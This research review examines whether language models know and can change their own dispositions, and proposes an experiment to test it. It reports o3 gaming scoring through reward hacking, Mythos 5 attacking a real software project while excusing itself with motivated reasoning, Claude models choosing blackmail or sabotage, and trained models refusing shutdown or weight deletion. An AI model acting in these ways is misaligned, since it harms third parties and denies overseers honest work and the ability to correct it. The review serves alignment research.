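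They also varied who the question was about and how much the model knew. The correlations between prediction and behaviour, averaged over models and tests, were:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after it saw how it had behaved in other conditions | 0.19 |
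| The same, after it saw the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after it saw the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after they saw the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. A model's answers also fitted other models (correlation 0.25) almost as well as they fitted the model that gave them (0.27). This difference is too small to be much evidence of self-knowledge. Recent large models such as GPT-5.5 weren't detectably better at this than smaller ones, though the study could have missed a small improvement.

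Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, training finished models a little further, on examples of a single tendency without ever naming it. They trained one model on economic choices in which the answer was always the riskier option. When they asked it to describe itself, it tended to say that it was bold or took risks. Another model, trained to write insecure code, could report that its code was insecure.

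Both results can be right, because Betley and colleagues gave each model one strong tendency and asked about it in broad terms, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models in which situations an ordinary tendency would be stronger. Our smoker could likewise know that she smokes heavily without knowing her triggers. Betley's models also show that a model can describe a tendency accurately and still have it, although these models knew only about the tendency and not its origin.

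If models know so little about when they do things, their explanations of why probably also come from general knowledge of AI. To learn the true origin of a disposition, a model might have to rely on its developers' records.

### Training a model to know itself

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to particular prompts. They did this better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with 30,000 examples. One model's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its behaviour across many situations hardly improved.

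The researchers then trained four models, each on records of its own bias towards answering yes. They measured this bias by comparing how often a model claimed a trait when "yes" meant it had the trait with how often it did so when "no" meant that. All four models became better at predicting their bias, but the training also changed the bias itself, by between 0.04 and 0.27 depending on the model. A model trained on its own record could therefore end up partly describing its earlier behaviour.

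Any further training can disturb a model's behaviour, so this isn't strong evidence that self-knowledge changes a disposition. The change also wasn't specifically a weakening. On a separate test of demographic bias, three of the four models came to behave more like other models, which might happen whatever the records contained. Training copies of the same models on equally long but false records could show whether the self-knowledge mattered.

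### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Even a model that judges its conduct correctly may not act on that judgement. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes models that got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the work. After OpenAI's o3 produced a plan to do this, METR asked it whether the plan fitted what the user wanted, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its conduct was fine, so it didn't always recognise the problem.

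METR also tried telling the model in advance how to behave. On one task, o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 80% of attempts (16 of 20) with the original wording. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of 95% (19 of 20) when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. With so few attempts, the request may not have made things worse, but it didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

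METR's explanation is that o3 exploited the scoring because training rewarded strategies that scored well, and such exploits do. o3 could have learned what users want from other parts of its training without that knowledge much affecting how it pursued high scores.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in much newer models. During one of the institute's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines whether the model attacked the project because it thought the maintainer was part of the test.

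The researchers edited a summary the model had written of its own work just before a key step in the attack. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, they let the model continue its task in a simulation. In others, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test. After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every simulated run.

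Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it may have suspected it was being tested. All the follow-up runs were simulations, so it was reasonable for a model to doubt that the maintainer was real.

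These judgements were about an action, not about where a disposition came from. But if a model attacks despite knowing that the attack would harm someone, there is little reason to think that learning its willingness to attack came from training would stop it.

The knowledge may never have come up during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues asked their questions in separate runs, so a model that was attacking hadn't just been reminded of the harm. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm. Perhaps these models resembled Schwarz and Clore's students, who knew that it was raining but needed someone to mention it. Asking the questions in the middle of the task, and then letting the model continue, would help test this explanation.

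When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and called this motivated reasoning. The result is worrying for the hope that a model will correct a bad disposition by thinking about it, because Mythos 5 often used its thinking to find an excuse.

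A direct prohibition worked much better than evidence. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The added text did not change the model's weights, so this seems similar to what happened with Quinn's students, who gained control over their habit without weakening it.

### Teaching a model what it is

Training on statements about the self can change a model's choices even when the statements contain no recommendations. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short conversations about what "I" refers to when a model uses it. Depending on the version, a model learned that it was its weights, the program currently running, its whole family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each version used 1,200 conversations, which Hao and Ho had filtered to remove any wish,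 intention or value judgement. For example, a model could learn that it would end when nobody had a copy of its weights, but not that this would be bad.

They then described a maintainer who wanted to end one of these five things permanently, and asked the model whether to approve. They had ruled out any effect on the quality of its work. Compared with the original models:

- versions that identified with the running program refused to end it 52 percentage points more often
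- versions that identified with their weights refused to delete them 45 points more often
- versions that identified with their family refused to retire it 27 points more often
- versions that identified with their preferences refused to replace them 24 points more often
- versions that identified with their goal refused to replace it 8 points more often.

The training didn't make models more protective in general. In 14 of the 20 other combinations, such as asking a model that identified with its family to give up its goal, refusals became less common. Models that identified with their weights approved a shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical copy would replace them, and in 18% when an unrelated model would.

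The goal version is especially relevant to the argument about reflective AI because its definition included the statement that how the model came to have its objective makes no difference. After this training, models ranked their present goal first far more often when choosing what to carry over to a new system, and were slightly more likely to refuse to have it replaced. So a developer can apparently teach a model to keep a goal regardless of its origin. But the statement about origins was only part of the definition, and none of the five versions taught the opposite, that training gave the model its goal and could remove it.

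These results show only what the models endorsed when they picked from written options in imagined situations. They could act differently with real access to their own weights.

### Teaching a model to doubt itself

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took their hypothesis from psychotherapy. Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, held that a single belief about oneself can shape how a person reacts to events, what they notice and whether they try. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model that learned only the reactions would also pick up the belief and its other effects.

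Researchers trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One set contained the reactions of someone who believed they were incapable, and another contained reactions to the same events by someone who believed they were capable. Four more sets covered beliefs about being worthless, worthy, unlovable and lovable. Hardly any of the reactions named the belief.

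The models then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians on topics the training hadn't covered, such as how they would cope with a problem or explain an event. They chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

The belief also affected how readily the models answered questions in other tasks. In the three models that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, the "incapable" versions answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the "capable" versions on questions that both could answer correctly.

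Wu and colleagues also presented these reactions as someone else's thoughts, as entries in a thought record, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. Therapists use such records and worksheets to help patients step back from their thoughts and examine them. Models trained on these versions still picked up the belief, at half to four-fifths of the original strength.

### Teaching a model why

Anthropic's researchers have used explanation to remove bad behavior from Claude models, which in earlier tests had sometimes chosen blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training these behaviors out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

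Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. The rate of bad conduct fell from 22% to 15%, which is disappointing given that similarity. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1%.

A less obvious method, training on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked as well with a small fraction of the text. It also improved the model's conduct on a broader audit more than training on dilemmas like those in the test did, which suggests that the model had learned something general. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the document describing its intended character, the rate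 of bad conduct was 19%.

This is some of the best evidence that teaching a model reasons can change its disposition, even when those reasons are no longer in its context. But the reasons were about why an action was right or wrong, not where the model's tendency to blackmail had come from. Answers with good reasons may also have been better in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. In another experiment, a large set of documents about Claude's intended character, emphasizing stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were openly fictional, so a model can apparently improve without learning anything about its own past.

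The researchers, on the other hand, benefited from having a theory about what caused the bad behavior. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and hadn't prepared it to use tools on its own, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on the text it was first trained on, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This theory suggested training Claude on better stories. Knowing the cause helped the researchers because they could change the model, much as it helps a doctor who can reduce a Parkinson's patient's medication.

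### Telling compared with training

Wu and colleagues tested whether stating a belief in the prompt of an untrained model has the same effects as training on it. In some tests, the prompt also included a description of the character or some of the training examples. Prompting produced the same behavioural effects as training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, even though it doesn't change the weights. In the other two, which both involved tasks about competence in one particular model, only training worked.

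So telling a model something about itself can change what it does. But the prompts had an advantage, because their character descriptions mentioned some of the patterns the questionnaire measured. When Wu and colleagues controlled for the similar wording, the prompts' effect on the questionnaire almost disappeared, while the effect of training remained. The prompted models may have been playing the part the prompt described, while the trained models had generalised from reactions to late buses.

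The content of the text also matters. Mythos 5 did not act on 16 pieces of evidence about its target, but it usually obeyed a prohibition. Beliefs about themselves influenced the smaller models in Wu's study, perhaps because nothing in their training strongly opposed those beliefs. A request to stop cheating had little effect on o3, whose training had probably rewarded cheating many times.

Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts about Claude's intended character better when trained on documents than on conversations containing the same information. They warn that a model might still memorise such a document without internalising it. That model would resemble a patient who can recite her therapist's explanation but behaves as before.

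### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments measured whether telling a model where one of its dispositions came from weakens that disposition. Lucassen and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of reflection. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solve equations, starting with a method that often wouldn't work, and interrupted them to ask whether they should change their approach. They then compared the models' answers with when the models actually changed approach. A separate experiment looked for circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller. The more capable model was more inclined to reconsider its approach when there was reason to, and its preferences were less stable. The study compared only two old models, and changing a method for solving equations is very different from changing one's values.

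A direct test could start with one of Wu and colleagues' "incapable" models, because the researchers know exactly which few hundred sentences made it unwilling to answer. The model's reluctance also seems to depend on something like a belief about its own ability. Learning that this belief came from sentences about things like reactions to late buses should undermine it, since they are no evidence of whether the model knows the capital of Mongolia. If learning the origin of a trained disposition can ever weaken it, it should do so in this case.

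The researchers could give the model one of several texts before asking it factual questions:

- a true account of how training made it reluctant to answer
- an equally detailed but false account, for instance that a programmer had written the reluctance in as a rule
- a statement that it says "I don't know" too often, without any cause
- an instruction to answer whenever it can
- a passage of the same length about something else.

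If the true account reduced the reluctance more than the plain statement did, knowing the cause would have had an effect beyond knowing the tendency. If the false account worked just as well, the truth of the explanation wouldn't have mattered. Some accounts should also describe the reluctance as an accident, and others as what the developers wanted. Otherwise the model might treat any mention of training as a hint that it should change, and the researchers would be measuring its obedience.

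A test like this could be much larger than most studies of people. If the model said "I don't know" to 30% of the questions it could answer, about 300 independent trials with each text would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%.

To test whether longer reflection helps, the researchers could have some copies of the model reason at length about the account before answering, and have others reason for just as long about an unrelated subject. They should read the reasoning as well as count the answers, in case the longer reasoning contains excuses, as Mythos 5's did.

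To look for a lasting change, the researchers would have to train separate copies of the model on each of the five texts and test them without any of the texts in the prompt. The copies trained on the unrelated passage would show how much further training alone shifts the disposition. Blandfort and Pawar's result shows why this comparison is needed.

Researchers might be able to tell a weaker disposition from better control. Wu and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with each belief, and adding the pattern to an untrained model produced up to 60% of the effect of training. If the true account made the model answer more questions and also reduced this pattern, the disposition would seem to have weakened. If the answers changed but the pattern stayed as strong, the change would look more like better control, as when a person resists an urge. This measure would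 be rough, since the pattern captures only part of the belief.

The researchers could measure endorsement by asking the model to approve or reject a proposal to remove the reluctance, as Hao and Ho did with other attributes. If the model had tools to edit its own weights, like Fan and colleagues' model, they could give it the chance to remove the reluctance itself.

They should then repeat the test with a disposition that doesn't seem to rest on a belief, such as the taste for risk that Betley and colleagues trained into a model. Hume would expect the true account to weaken that disposition much less. A disposition that training had rewarded thousands of times, like o3's habit of exploiting the scoring, would be an even harder test, since a few hundred sentences about everyday mishaps may affect a model much less than repeated reward does.
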